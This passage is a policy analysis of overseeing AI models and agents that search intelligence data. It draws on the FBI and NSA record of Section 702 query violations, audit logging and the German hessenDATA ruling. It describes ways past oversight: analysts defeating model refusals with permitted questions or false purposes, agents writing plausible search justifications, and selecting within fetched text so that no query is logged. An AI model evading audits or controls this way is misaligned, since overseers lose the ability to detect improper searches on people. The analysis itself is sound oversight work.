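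None of these tests includes a user who wants the information for an improper reason. In *PrivacyLens* and *AgentCIScope*, the user has a proper task and the violation occurs when the agent tells someone else too much. In the protest case, the analyst who asks the question is also the recipient. Proper and improper questions share four of the five elements of contextual integrity, because the same store supplies the same kind of facts about the same people to the same analyst. Only the condition differs, and the model has to infer it from what the analyst types.

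If the agency instructs the model not to identify Americans who organize protests unless the messages link them to a foreign government, the model would probably refuse a direct question about who is organizing Saturday's protest. No access list could do that. The refusal would stop a careless analyst and remind an honest one of the rule. A determined analyst could ask the permitted question about foreign money and look for names in the evidence, or claim a purpose that the model cannot check. An instruction also controls what the model says more reliably than what it looks up. In Wen and Li's interview tests, models often found a name before withholding it.

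An agency can test and replace a separate classifier without changing the main model, but the classifier can make many errors across thousands of questions. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to check whether a user's role permitted each request and answer. It was right 85 percent of the time on a set of invented roles and documents, which the researchers say is not yet good enough for deployment. If a purpose classifier were right 85 percent of the time on both proper and improper questions, and 100 of every 10,000 questions were improper, it would catch 85 improper questions, miss 15 and block 1,485 proper ones. Training a much more accurate classifier would require reliable examples of improper questions, but the text of a question often doesn't reveal whether it is improper.

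A filter on a model's answers can look for names or account numbers. But Bhatt and colleagues note that if the model was trained on restricted files, the filter cannot tell whether an answer draws on documents that the user is not allowed to read.

People can also get around restrictions that depend on a model's own behavior, so an agency cannot treat refusals as a guarantee.

### Removing knowledge from a trained model

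Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If it worked reliably, an agency could fine-tune a model on its files and later comply with an order to delete some of them.

Knowledge removed from a model often does not stay removed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites several experiments in which researchers restored removed knowledge with only a small amount of data, either through further training or by including the data in the prompt. Restoration through the prompt matters most for a model connected to a record store, because retrieval adds text to the prompt with every question. Unless the agency also removes the related records from the store, retrieval may restore the knowledge.

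In the protest case, a court might order the agency to delete the organizers' messages. If the model retrieves the messages from a store, the agency can delete them there, but a model fine-tuned on them would have to unlearn them. Unlearning removes a fact for every purpose. If the model unlearned who arranged the bus, the analyst investigating foreign money would lose that lead too.

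## What oversight reports record about misuse of FBI and NSA searches

Long before agencies had language models, FBI employees broke the rules for searching Section 702 data by running ordinary name searches. The public record covers about a decade of violations and fixes, so it is the best evidence on which controls change how people search. The fullest account is the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered when it renewed Section 702 in 2024. The FBI designed its fixes for employees who type their own searches, and several would work differently if a model wrote the searches and the reasons for them.

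### How the violations grew

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check FBI searches of Section 702 data against the query standard, which requires a proper purpose, a specific factual basis and a reasonable design. For several years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, they found no serious problem. From about 2016 they found more and more noncompliant queries, and they attributed many of these to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. For example, employees would search for a whole group of people to see whether the data held anything damaging about them, when they had a reason for searching the group but no specific reason for searching each person.

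A batch tool made this worse by letting a user run a long list of names or numbers under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of noncompliant queries.

In October 2018 the FISC found that the FBI's search procedures, as its employees applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. One cause was that the FBI and its reviewers disagreed about what made a search "reasonably likely" to return foreign intelligence. The court also criticized the FBI's records. The FBI's searches on Americans were hard to review because the FBI, unlike the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, did not require a written reason for each one.

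The FBI began requiring a reason in 2019, but it let employees pick one from a drop-down list of common situations. The violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 reviewers reported:

- a batch search on people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020
- searches on people suspected of involvement in the January 6, 2021 breach of the Capitol
- batch searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
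- searches on members of Congress

In all of these cases, the employees lacked specific facts suggesting that Section 702 data would contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Searching for evidence of a crime was still permitted at the time. The search on arrested protesters is the real case most similar to the hypothetical one of the analyst and Saturday's protest. But unlike the analyst, the FBI employee entered identifiers for particular people, so reviewers could see whom the search was about.

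Reviewers also found more than 60,000 queries in 2021 with the wrong label for whether the search term identified an American. In over 90 percent of these, the employee had labeled a search on an American as a search on someone else. The extra protections for Americans depend on that label, so this error can keep them from being applied.

Another rule, which failed almost completely, required the FBI from 2018 to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches run only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI never applied for one, and the Justice Department reported several violations. The rule depended on employees recording that a search had a purely criminal purpose. When the FBI reported that it had run no such searches on Americans in three months, the FISC said this "strains credulity". A warrant requirement that depends on the searcher's own description of the purpose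 could fail in the same way.

### The repairs

FBI systems used to include Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, because the FBI didn't want to miss threats. As a result, many employees broke the rules without knowing they had searched that data. In June and August 2021, the FBI changed two of its systems to leave the data out unless users opted in.

The Inspector General found that this change had a "major impact", and the FISC saw no other apparent explanation for a steep fall in searches on Americans. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, puts the fall at 93 percent, from 3,171,012 searches in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second. That figure greatly overstates the effect, because one user's batch searches for possible American victims of a Russian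 cyber operation account for almost all of the first-half searches, and a new approval rule for batch searches also began in June. Still, the change clearly prevents accidental searches, which had caused many of the violations.

Excluding the data by default should work equally well with an AI agent, provided that only a person can change the setting. Ordinary software can block the agent's access to the data until an employee allows it for a particular task. An agent that could choose its own sources would probably include all of them, for much the same reason that the FBI once did.

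From June 2021, an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023, a batch of any size. The evidence is strongest for this repair. Reviewers traced tens of thousands of noncompliant searches to batches between 2019 and 2021. They now check every batch, and the Inspector General reports only two searches that failed the query standard after the rule covered all batches. Part of the improvement is because employees were running very few batches by then. But searches run in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff still found only a few violations.

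An agent is like a batch tool because one instruction can start many searches. The 2024 reform law requires a lawyer's approval for "batch job technology (or successor tool)", and a court could read those words to include an agent. However, a lawyer can read all of a batch's search terms before it runs but can't do that for an agent, which adds terms as it goes. The lawyer could instead approve the first search and require the agent to stop before it searches for anyone new.

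In fall 2021 the FBI replaced a drop-down list of reasons with a text box, where employees had to state in their own words the facts behind each search on an American. The share of reviewed searches that did not meet the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year after the 2024 law. These figures are not fully comparable, because the earlier ones come from samples of field offices in which a single employee could change the rate a lot. The FBI also introduced new training and approval rules over the same years. The Inspector General concludes only that written reasons "likely contributed" to the drop, by making employees think about the standard before they searched and by helping reviewers judge the search afterward.

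A model would weaken this fix more than any other, because employees could let it fill in the text box without thinking about the standard. The text box would then work much like the drop-down list, but reviewers would find the problem harder to notice because every entry would look different. Written reasons would still help reviewers who checked the facts cited in them.

The FBI has already moved toward using software to help employees write their reasons for searches. Its internal audit office built a training tool called Query Assistant, which it planned to launch in August 2025. The tool rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and compares it with past violations. Its developers were also exploring machine learning to help employees write their reasons. Such help might catch honest mistakes, but it could also teach employees which wording passes review.

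The FBI used to require employees to write a reason for a search on an American only before they opened the results. Reviewers found several cases in which employees got around this rule and read the results without writing a reason. In September 2023 the FBI changed its systems so that a search on an American would not run until the user had entered a reason, which ended those workarounds. The same check would stop an AI agent just as reliably, but it would only ensure that the agent entered a reason, not that the reason was valid.

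The new check also depends on users labeling their searches correctly. Before the change, one employee labeled a search on an American as a search on a non-American to read the results without giving a reason, and the new check would not have stopped this. Software could help catch such mislabeling. Query Assistant already recognizes likely American phone numbers, addresses and passport numbers and asks the user to confirm a label that doesn't match.

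Since June 2023, an FBI employee who negligently runs a search that breaks the rules loses access to the data until they complete more training. After a second case within 24 months, a lawyer must approve all of the employee's searches for at least two weeks. A third case leads to a full review of whether the employee should keep access. The FBI refers suspected reckless or deliberate misuse to internal investigators.

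By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 matters under these rules. It found negligence in six and referred one employee for investigation over searches on members of media organizations. Many of the other cases involved typing errors and similar slips, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean the FBI was lenient. The Inspector General thinks the penalties probably improved compliance but could not measure by how much.

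Penalties work because employees care about their access and careers. If an AI agent ran an improper search, the FBI would have to penalize the person who started or approved it. Its rules have allowed penalties against approvers since July 2024. But an employee who relied on an officially approved tool would have a good defense against a charge of negligence. A fault in the AI agent could also affect every user at once, and retraining one employee would not fix it.

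The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, passed in April 2024, made most of these fixes law. It also requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search on an American before it is run, unless there is a threat of death or serious injury. The FBI allows only lawyers to give this approval. The act required the Justice Department to review, within 180 days, every search labeled as being on an American. Under the act, this duty ended no later than April 20, 2026. The Inspector General recommended that the reviews continue, and the FBI replied that it would keep working with the Justice Department on them.

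The report attributes the FBI's recent results partly to advance approval. That judgment is based partly on the reviewers' opinion and partly on the kind of errors that remain. Most of the searches that still failed the standard did so because the employee misspelled a term or left out a limit after a lawyer had approved the search.

The FBI's deputy director must approve searches on politicians and journalists, and this stricter requirement is harder to judge because the FBI keeps no record of refusals. Paul Abbate, who held the post for most of the period, said he had refused several requests. The Inspector General recommended that the FBI start recording refusals, but the FBI objected that this would take resources without giving Americans any more privacy.

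Approving and reviewing every search is practical only when there are few. FBI employees ran about 9,000 labeled searches on Americans in the first year of the new law, or roughly 25 a day. Between 1,500 and 2,500 employees searched Section 702 data that year. If 2,000 employees each asked an AI agent one question a day, and each question led to five searches on Americans, the lawyers would receive 10,000 requests a day. They would have to approve whole tasks instead of single searches, or rely on software to sort the requests.

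### Results in the first year of the new law

Between April 20, 2024 and April 20, 2025, reviewers examined about 9,089 queries that FBI employees had labeled as U.S. person queries. They found 127 noncompliant, or 1.4 percent. Of these, 68 failed the query standard itself:

| Why the search failed the standard | Number |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Missing limit or overly broad search | 13 |
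| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |

A typing error makes a query noncompliant because the FBI has no grounds to search for what the employee typed by mistake. Most of the other noncompliant queries met the standard but lacked a lawyer's approval. Almost half of the queries without approval occurred in the first two months of the new rule.

An AI agent would make few typing errors, and software could keep its searches within the approved limits. That might eliminate 50 of the 68 failures and raise compliance with the standard from 99.3 to 99.8 percent. The other 18 failures, searches without enough facts to justify them, are more serious, and a model that writes convincing reasons could make them harder to find. The official compliance rate could therefore improve while reviewers missed more improper searches.

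Reviewers check only some of the searches that employees label as not being on Americans. In reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division, they examined 10,667 such searches and found 149 noncompliant. Of those, 64 were actually searches on Americans, and employees had not obtained approval for 57 of them. Another 43 came from one employee who was searching for spam to remove it, which the rules now allow.

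The 64 mislabeled searches are only 0.6 percent of the total, but they come from a group that reviewers see only part of. At that rate, 100,000 such searches in a year would include about 600 searches on Americans that might never get a full review. This estimate is uncertain because one employee who relied on outdated guidance was responsible for more than half of the mislabeled searches that reviewers found that year.

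The Inspector General did not examine individual searches and relied on the judgment of the Justice Department lawyers who review them. These lawyers also represent the government before the FISC, which could make them sympathetic to the FBI, but they found and reported many of the earlier violations. They work from logs that the FBI supplies and cannot enter its systems. The FBI's audit unit, which reviews the same searches, had only three employees and three contractors, and more than a dozen vacancies.

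The Inspector General also warned that one year is too short to conclude the problems are over. The counts leave out searches that employees ran through a filter tool, so Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center, argued that the true number of searches on Americans and the tool's violation rate remain unknown.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff also found that compliance was high, but they relied largely on the same reviews, so their report adds little independent confirmation. The Board did not vote on the report. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a slightly higher rate of 98.9 percent but does not state the period it covers.

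### Why the number of searches fell

The FBI's searches on Americans fell by more than 99 percent between 2021 and 2024, then rose by about a third in 2025.

| Twelve months to the end of November | FBI searches on Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These official figures leave out repeated uses of the same search term. This helps explain why the 2024 figure is lower than the 9,089 searches that reviewers examined over a slightly different period.

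Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board find two explanations for the drop in FBI searches plausible. One is that the reforms stopped searches that employees should never have run. The FISC saw the drop as a sign that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. The other explanation is that employees have become reluctant to run proper searches and may miss threats. Witnesses told the Inspector General that colleagues disliked the paperwork, were tired of audits and feared punishment, which some called "FISA jail". None of the employees interviewed said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has studied the causes systematically. ODNI (2026) attributes the low numbers largely to technical and policy controls, along with "individual caution".

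The 2025 increase offers a small test of whether FBI employees had been holding back valuable searches. According to an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 38 percent of searches on Americans returned any Section 702 data in 2024, but only 28 percent did in 2025. That works out to about 2,100 successful searches in each year, even though the FBI ran nearly 1,900 more searches in 2025. If employees had been holding back many valuable searches in 2024, the number of successful ones should probably have risen as they became more confident.

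This is weak evidence against reluctance as the explanation. The mix of cases may have changed, and an empty result can be useful if it rules someone out. The FBI also told the Board's staff that in 2025 it had more material to search for in criminal cases, where prosecutors must give evidence to the defense.

A lower count of searches doesn't prove that employees read fewer of Americans' messages. Justice Department officials passed on anecdotal reports that some FBI employees were reading through the data by hand to avoid running searches. An AI agent could do the same on a far larger scale by reading every new message in a case file without searching for an American.

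Both readings depend on searching taking effort. Employees have to write a reason, fill in a long form and wait for a lawyer. An AI model could do the writing, so if the paperwork is keeping the number of searches low, that number would probably rise again, whether or not the extra searches were proper.

### The NSA's record

The public record of NSA violations is older and less extensive than the FBI's. In August 2013, the Washington Post published an internal NSA audit from May 2012 that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. The audit counted 2,776 incidents in the previous year in which staff had collected, stored, accessed or shared protected communications without authorization. Most were unintentional, and many did not involve Section 702.

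A month later, the NSA's inspector general disclosed 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. Several employees had looked up spouses or romantic partners. On the first day with access, one employee searched for six email addresses belonging to an American former girlfriend. An audit found the searches four days later.

The Justice Department and ODNI now assess the program jointly twice a year. Drawing on those assessments, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report that the NSA followed its targeting rules, which govern which foreigners' messages it collects, at least 99.82 percent of the time from 2021 through 2024. The staff give no percentage for searches, but describe compliance at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center as consistently high.

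Together, the three agencies approved or used 4,684 search terms for Americans in 2022 and 7,724 in 2025. ODNI attributes most of the increase to NSA work on terrorism and cyber threats. The totals are not directly comparable with the FBI's, because the NSA's count covers only searches of message contents and may include approved terms that were never used.

The NSA approves search terms in advance, and an analyst may use an approved term more than once. Approving terms could suit an agent better than approving each search, because ordinary software can block any term that isn't on the approved list. In the protest case, the agent could still run the analyst's first query, but it could not search for the bus organizer's address until a lawyer had added it to the list.

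## Audit logs and the searches they missed

Reviewers could count the FBI's violations only because its systems recorded searches. To judge whether a search had a proper purpose, a reviewer needs to know who ran it, when, with what term and for what reason, and must be able to check the facts behind that reason. The Justice Department lawyers who review FBI searches on Americans get most of this. According to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, each record includes the search term, the date, the employee's identity and the written justification.

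For about ten years, one of the FBI's tools let employees search for people without recording the searches.

### The duty to record searches on Americans

In January 2018 Congress ordered the agencies to adopt search procedures under which, in the words of the U.S. Code, "a record is kept of each United States person query term". The FBI already recorded every search term but did not note which ones identified Americans. The government argued that this satisfied the law because a complete list necessarily included the terms for Americans. The FISC disagreed in October 2018, and the government appealed.

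The appeal went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISC. The court's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2019) shows that one judge made the government's lawyer read the provision aloud and treated its wording as an answer to the government's case. In July 2019, the court ruled in *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018* that FBI records must show, as far as reasonably feasible, whether a search term identifies an American. If the records did not mark these terms, a reviewer could investigate a single search but could not count the searches on Americans or draw a representative sample of them.

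The government had objected that sorting terms by nationality would drain resources and produce unreliable records. The court replied that employees did not have to investigate everyone they searched for and could instead apply standard presumptions or write "unknown".

The government was partly right about reliability. A quarterly report from December 2024 listed 2,275 FBI searches on Americans. It also listed 56 searches that employees had wrongly recorded as not being on Americans and 261 wrongly recorded as being on Americans, though 113 of the 261 were entered that way deliberately during system tests. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which approved the Section 702 procedures that March, concluded that the FBI still needed to improve these records. Even so, imperfect labels are much better than none, because reviewers use them to decide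 which searches to check in full.

The Court of Review did not require a written reason for each search on an American, although it called this a "modest measure" with clear benefits. Reviewers at the time relied mainly on employees' memories of why they had searched. The court was too optimistic in suggesting that a check mark next to a pre-written reason might be enough. Violations continued under the FBI's drop-down list, which worked in much the same way.

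### A menu that ran searches

The FBI's main system for Section 702 data has a tool called the participants filter. An employee picks a case file, or the phone number or email address of a foreign target. A drop-down menu then lists the people who have been in contact with that target and how many times each one appears. When the employee selects a person, the system displays that person's messages.

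Suppose an employee's search on a foreign target returns 5,000 messages. The menu lists 300 people, and one of them is an American pastor with 40 messages. The employee clicks on the pastor's name and reads all 40. Until 2025, the employee could do this without typing the pastor's name, giving a reason or asking a lawyer for approval. The audit log recorded the first search but not the click.

In August 2024, the Justice Department lawyers who review FBI searches noticed the filter during a visit to a field office, where they sometimes watch employees use this system. They told the FISC, which ordered the government to keep it informed. In February 2025 they concluded that the filter ran a new search, using the selected person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting the results of an earlier one. The FBI switched the filter off that month. It had been in use since 2014, according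 to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff.

Nobody knows how often employees used the filter to find Americans, because the system did not record each use. The FBI did have records for a different mistake described in the same Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion, a coding error that had stopped the system from deleting about 72 million items on time. Those records showed that employees had opened 130,514 items after they should have been deleted, and that information from them had gone into 193 reports or other disclosures. The FBI could then start recalling those disclosures.

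The Justice Department lawyers thought that most, though not necessarily all, of the filter searches would have met the query standard if the original search did, because each was narrower. But any filter search on an American probably broke the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the lawyers found no indication that employees had used the filter for especially sensitive searches or only to look for evidence of a crime, but this is weak reassurance because the searches left no records.

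The Board's staff consider the privacy risk minimal because the filter almost always showed employees messages that the original search had already returned. This is reasonable as a point about access, since the employee in the example could lawfully have read all 5,000 messages and could not have used the filter to find the pastor's messages in unrelated cases. But few people would read 5,000 messages, and the filter picked out the 40 that involved one American. The rules require a reason for singling out an American in this way, so the staff's view seems to understate the risk.

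The FBI changed the filter so that each use counts as a query and brings up the usual prompts. It turned the filter back on later in 2025, after the Justice Department approved the new version.

The case also changes how to read the FBI's compliance rate, which covers only what the FBI counted as a query. The Inspector General's figure of 1.4 percent noncompliant covers the year from April 2024, and the old filter was running for about ten months of that year. If, for illustration, employees had used it on Americans 1,000 times in those months without the required approval, adding those searches to the 9,089 that reviewers examined would raise the noncompliant share from 1.4 to about 11 percent. The true number of unapproved searches could be far smaller or larger. The published rate is good evidence about the searches employees typed into the ordinary search form, but little evidence about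 their other uses of the data.

### The secret ruling of March 2026

The FISC renewed its approval of Section 702 in March 2026, in an opinion that the government has kept classified. The public knows about its contents from press reports. *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (VPNLab.io, 2026) summarizes a WIRED report from October 26. According to that summary, the court objected that analysts had used certain search filters to find Americans' messages without the legally required approval, written reason or record. It still approved another year of surveillance.

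This is a secondhand account of a document that few people have read, but it closely resembles the documented history of the participants filter. The FBI had already repaired that filter by then, so the court's objection probably concerns other tools. If so, the problem extends beyond one outdated FBI system.

The dispute over publication is better documented. The government must declassify significant FISC opinions within 180 days. It released the March 2025 opinion after 178 days but missed the September 13 deadline for the 2026 opinion, as *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported later that month. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff asked the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General to explain the delay by November 6 and name the officials responsible.

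Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of misusing Section 702 and breaking the law to hide it. The missed deadline supports the accusation of illegal concealment. The accusation of misuse is harder to assess without the court's opinion, because tools that don't require employees to enter a reason for a search can cause many violations that no employee intended.

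On November 24 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act, after the office did not respond to an October request. The government had apparently not released the opinion by early December. EPIC argues that access matters more now because Congress is under pressure to restore the lapsed law before its session ends. Members of Congress who rely on the published compliance rates would want to know which searches those rates leave out.

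### Whether a model's retrievals would count

The filter case supports treating a search written by a model as a query. When an FBI employee clicked on a name, the click counted as a query even though the employee typed nothing, because the software used the named person's account as a search term to retrieve raw messages. The same should apply when a model supplies the account.

The March 2025 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court describes a second case that supports this view. An NSA system can automatically search Section 702 data for identifiers the agency already monitors under Executive Order 12333, and nobody confirms that each search meets the query standard. The government argued that internal policies limit those identifiers so tightly that every search would have a proper foreign intelligence purpose. The court found that the government had not fully supported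 this claim and asked for more information, including whether any of the identifiers could belong to Americans. It therefore applied the ordinary standard to automated searches, even though people had chosen the identifiers in advance.

The terms used in a model's search determine whether it counts as a search on an American. The search procedures that the Court of Review examined in 2019 defined a U.S. person query term as one reasonably likely to identify one or more specific Americans, alone or combined with other information. Their examples included names and unique titles. Under this definition, a question about the pastor of a particular church would probably qualify, even though it names nobody.

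The present definition probably does not cover what a model does with messages it has already fetched. The FBI's *Section 702 Querying Procedures* (2024) exclude sorting search results by attributes such as date and time. If the analyst asks for everything the bus sender wrote, and the model picks those messages from the twenty passages it has already read, the analyst gets much the same result as from the participants filter, but the model has retrieved nothing new. A court might decide that this goes beyond sorting, since a model can select by meaning and draw conclusions, but the word "retrieve" in the statute weighs against that reading.

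According to the Board's staff, the participants filter counted as a query because of how the FBI's system was configured. A filter that worked only on results already on the screen might not have counted, even if the employee saw the same messages. This distinction matters more as models read more text at once. A model that can read a whole case file could single out any of the 300 people in it after one recorded query. An agency could then report very few searches on Americans and near-perfect compliance while its analysts routinely asked about individual Americans.

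Congress or the FISC could extend the definition of a query to cover any step that singles out an American in raw data. Until then, an agency can log these steps without deciding whether they legally count as queries.

### What a log for a model would record

For a model, the four items that reviewers of FBI searches see are not enough, because one question may lead to dozens of searches. A useful log would hold at least six things:

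| Recorded item | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| The analyst's question, word for word | Whether it fits the assignment |
| The stated reason and the time of entry | Whether it came before the results, and whether its facts are true |
| Each search the model generated | Whether it looked for a particular American |
| Each document the model fetched | Whether the results justified the next search |
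| The answer | Whether it identifies people the assignment did not require |
| The model version and its instructions | Whether a fault affected other analysts too |

In the protest case, the question alone would show a reviewer that the analyst asked about organizers. If the analyst had asked about foreign money instead, the reviewer would need the rest of the log, which might show that the first twenty passages contained no sign of a foreign government, that the agent searched for three Americans' addresses anyway, and that the answer listed their names and roles. This would not prove an improper motive, but it would give the reviewer specific questions to ask the analyst. The list of fetched documents would also show when a model had found a name and withheld it, as often happened in the interview tests.

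The log should also record whether a person or a program took each step. An FBI system once used automatic alerts to mark certain items, including messages that appeared to be empty. Its deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed by an employee and keep it longer. When the government investigated, the FBI could not tell which marks had come from the alerts, so it does not know how much it kept for too long. An AI agent that saves notes and labels documents could cause the same confusion on a larger scale.

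A full log is sensitive too. If it copies every fetched passage, it becomes another store of raw messages, and the copies remain after the originals are deleted at five years. The agencies already face a similar problem with the software that monitors their employees' computer activity. The FBI told the FISC that its monitoring records probably include some raw surveillance data, and the court found that the FBI had not given the required training to people with access to them. In the protest case, the log would also contain a list of organizers, which the agency may have no right to keep.

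An agency can reduce this risk by logging a reference number for each passage instead of the text. Reviewers could then look up a passage until the agency deletes the original. After that, they could tell from the log only that the model had fetched something. They would therefore have to do their reviews well before the retention period ends, which seems reasonable if it avoids building a second archive.

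### Reviewing four million retrievals a day

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 analysts each ask a model 20 questions a day. For each question the model runs ten searches, and each search fetches twenty passages. Counting every fetched passage as one retrieval gives 200 retrievals per question:

1,000 analysts × 20 questions × 200 retrievals = 4,000,000 retrievals a day

The same work could be counted as 20,000 questions or 200,000 searches, so a published total would mean little unless the agency explained what it had counted.

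The agency could easily store the log, since even full copies of the passages, at 2,000 characters each, would take up only about 8 gigabytes a day. But it could not have people read it all. At one minute per retrieval, more than 8,000 reviewers would need eight hours to get through one day's log. If they read only the questions and answers, at five minutes per exchange, the agency would still need about 210 reviewers, many times the number of staff in the FBI's audit unit.

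An alternative is to read a random sample. Suppose 20 of each day's 20,000 questions are improper. Two reviewers reading 200 questions a day, or 1 percent, would find an improper one only about every five days, even if they recognized every one they read. If they read 3,000 questions over 15 working days and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one question in 1,000 was improper. Sampling can therefore give a good estimate of how common improper questions are, but in this example it leaves 99 percent of them unread.

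A sample can also mislead if it covers too few offices. In reviews of 17 FBI field divisions, listed in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion, 171 of 19,364 searches failed the query standard. One division ran 2 percent of the searches but accounted for 46 of the failures, or 27 percent. Without that division, the failure rate would have been 0.66 percent instead of 0.9. Before 2023, reviewers typically examined a 90-day period at selected offices and reached some of the smaller ones only once every four years. A log kept in one place would let reviewers sample every analyst's searches every week.

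Periodic reviews of samples uncovered the FBI's widespread violations, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General credits oversight with exposing them. But those violations were common, and many came in large batches, so they were much easier to find by sampling than rare misuse of a model would be.

For this reason the FBI checks every search labeled as being on an American and samples the rest. When a model runs the searches, the labeled ones alone could be too many for reviewers to check, as they could be for lawyers who approve searches in advance. If 5 percent of the 200,000 searches in the example used an American's name or address, reviewers would receive 10,000 a day, and software would have to do some of the checking.

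Software could do much of this auditing. The FBI's auditors check, among other things, whether the employee got approval from someone with the authority to give it, whether the search terms match the approved ones, and whether the employee applied the approved limits. Ordinary code can make these comparisons for every search on the day it happens. Deciding whether the stated facts justify the search takes judgment, so a language model would have to do it, with people checking its work.

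Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows more progress in displaying logs than in judging them. The FBI has dashboards that let its lawyers and senior managers monitor searches almost as they happen. The Inspector General could not measure the effect of the FBI's Query Assistant, which scores proposed searches for risk, because it had not yet launched at the time of the review. One witness doubted the scores' accuracy and worried that employees would rely on them too much. A study that Congress ordered on automatic, near-real-time monitoring concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce it within a year. The FBI's main Section 702 system is so old that some changes are impossible, and the plan to replace it had no firm date.

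New compliance software can also cause delays at first. The NSA began moving its compliance reporting to a new system in August 2024. In the three months before September, it was late in notifying overseers of 63 potential problems, such as a target who turned out to be in the United States. In the next three months it was late with 889, by an average of about 11 business days.

A language model that reviews logs could be useful even if it weren't very accurate. If it caught 90 percent of the improper questions and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the proper ones, it would flag 18 of the 20 improper questions in the example, along with about 400 proper ones. Four or five reviewers could read them all in a day. A reviewer would spend five minutes on each false alarm, whereas the same mistake by a filter on live questions would stop an analyst's legitimate work.

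Those accuracy figures are also invented, and they may be too high. In the 2025 test described earlier, a model that checked requests against users' roles was right 85 percent of the time, and purpose is harder to judge than role. No reviewer could reliably tell from the log whether some searches were proper, because a proper investigation and an improper one can leave the same log.

An agency could estimate how much the software misses by having people read a random sample of the questions it did not flag, but this would take a long time. With two improper questions a day among the roughly 19,600 unflagged ones, reviewers who read 200 of them daily would find one about every 49 working days.

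## European courts and regulators on automated analysis of personal data

Germany's constitutional court has limited the kinds of analysis police may run on data they already hold lawfully, whereas audits check for improper searches after analysts have run them. The German limits depend on how much the software could find out as well as on the purpose of the search, which is the main test under American surveillance rules.

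### The police platform in Hesse

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data-analysis platform made by the US company Palantir, and ran it as hessenDATA. The platform linked three police databases and added phone records, data from seized phones and internal police messages. One of the databases held case files, which name witnesses, people who filed complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access, and police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these, police were trying to prevent serious crimes, and the law did not require them to show a specific danger first.

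Hesse passed a law in 2018 authorizing police to run automated data analysis. Hamburg passed a nearly identical one in 2019 but had not used it when both laws came before the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). The court's judgment of February 16, 2023, published in English as *Automated data analysis*, found the power to run precautionary analysis unconstitutional in both states. It voided Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its own until September 30, 2023. Until then, police in Hesse could run an analysis only if they suspected a particularly serious crime and expected similar ones that would endanger lives or the security of the state. They had to explain this in writing each time and leave out data from wiretaps and similarly intrusive methods. The ruling did not affect the separate power to analyze data in order to avert a danger.

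### Why purpose limits were not enough

German constitutional law already had detailed rules on reusing police data. Data may serve as a lead in a new investigation if the same authority uses it for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, such as life or property. Using it for any other purpose requires a law that allows the change.

For data from intrusive surveillance, such a law must meet a test that the court calls "hypothetical recollection". Under this test, police may use the data for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow them to collect it again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. Suppose police tapped a phone to prevent a murder and now want to use the recordings to find out who painted graffiti on a bridge. They could not tap a phone over graffiti, so they may not use the recordings for that either. The data must also provide a specific lead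 in the individual case. Under a stricter rule for recordings from bugged homes and data from hacked computers, every new use requires a danger like the one that justified the original surveillance.

To apply these rules, the police have to know where each piece of data came from and why it was collected. At the hearing, everyone who addressed the point agreed that the police were not labeling their data in practice. Checking by hand was unrealistic because a single request for all phones near a cell tower produced around 100,000 items, and Hesse had two years of such requests available.

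Hesse's interior ministry also told the court that no one could ever rule out that a piece of data might help prevent the crimes in question. A purpose test applied this way excludes no data. The court did not decide whether Hesse had broken the purpose rules, because the complainants had not properly raised the issue, but the hearing is good evidence that such rules can exist without software applying them.

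The Bundesverfassungsgericht treated the analysis as a separate intrusion, which needs its own justification even if every record is perfectly labelled and serves a permitted purpose. It reasoned that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, so the amount they could learn depended on how much work they could do. Software removes that limit and can combine lawfully held records into a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could have assembled by hand.

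### Matching the analysis to the danger

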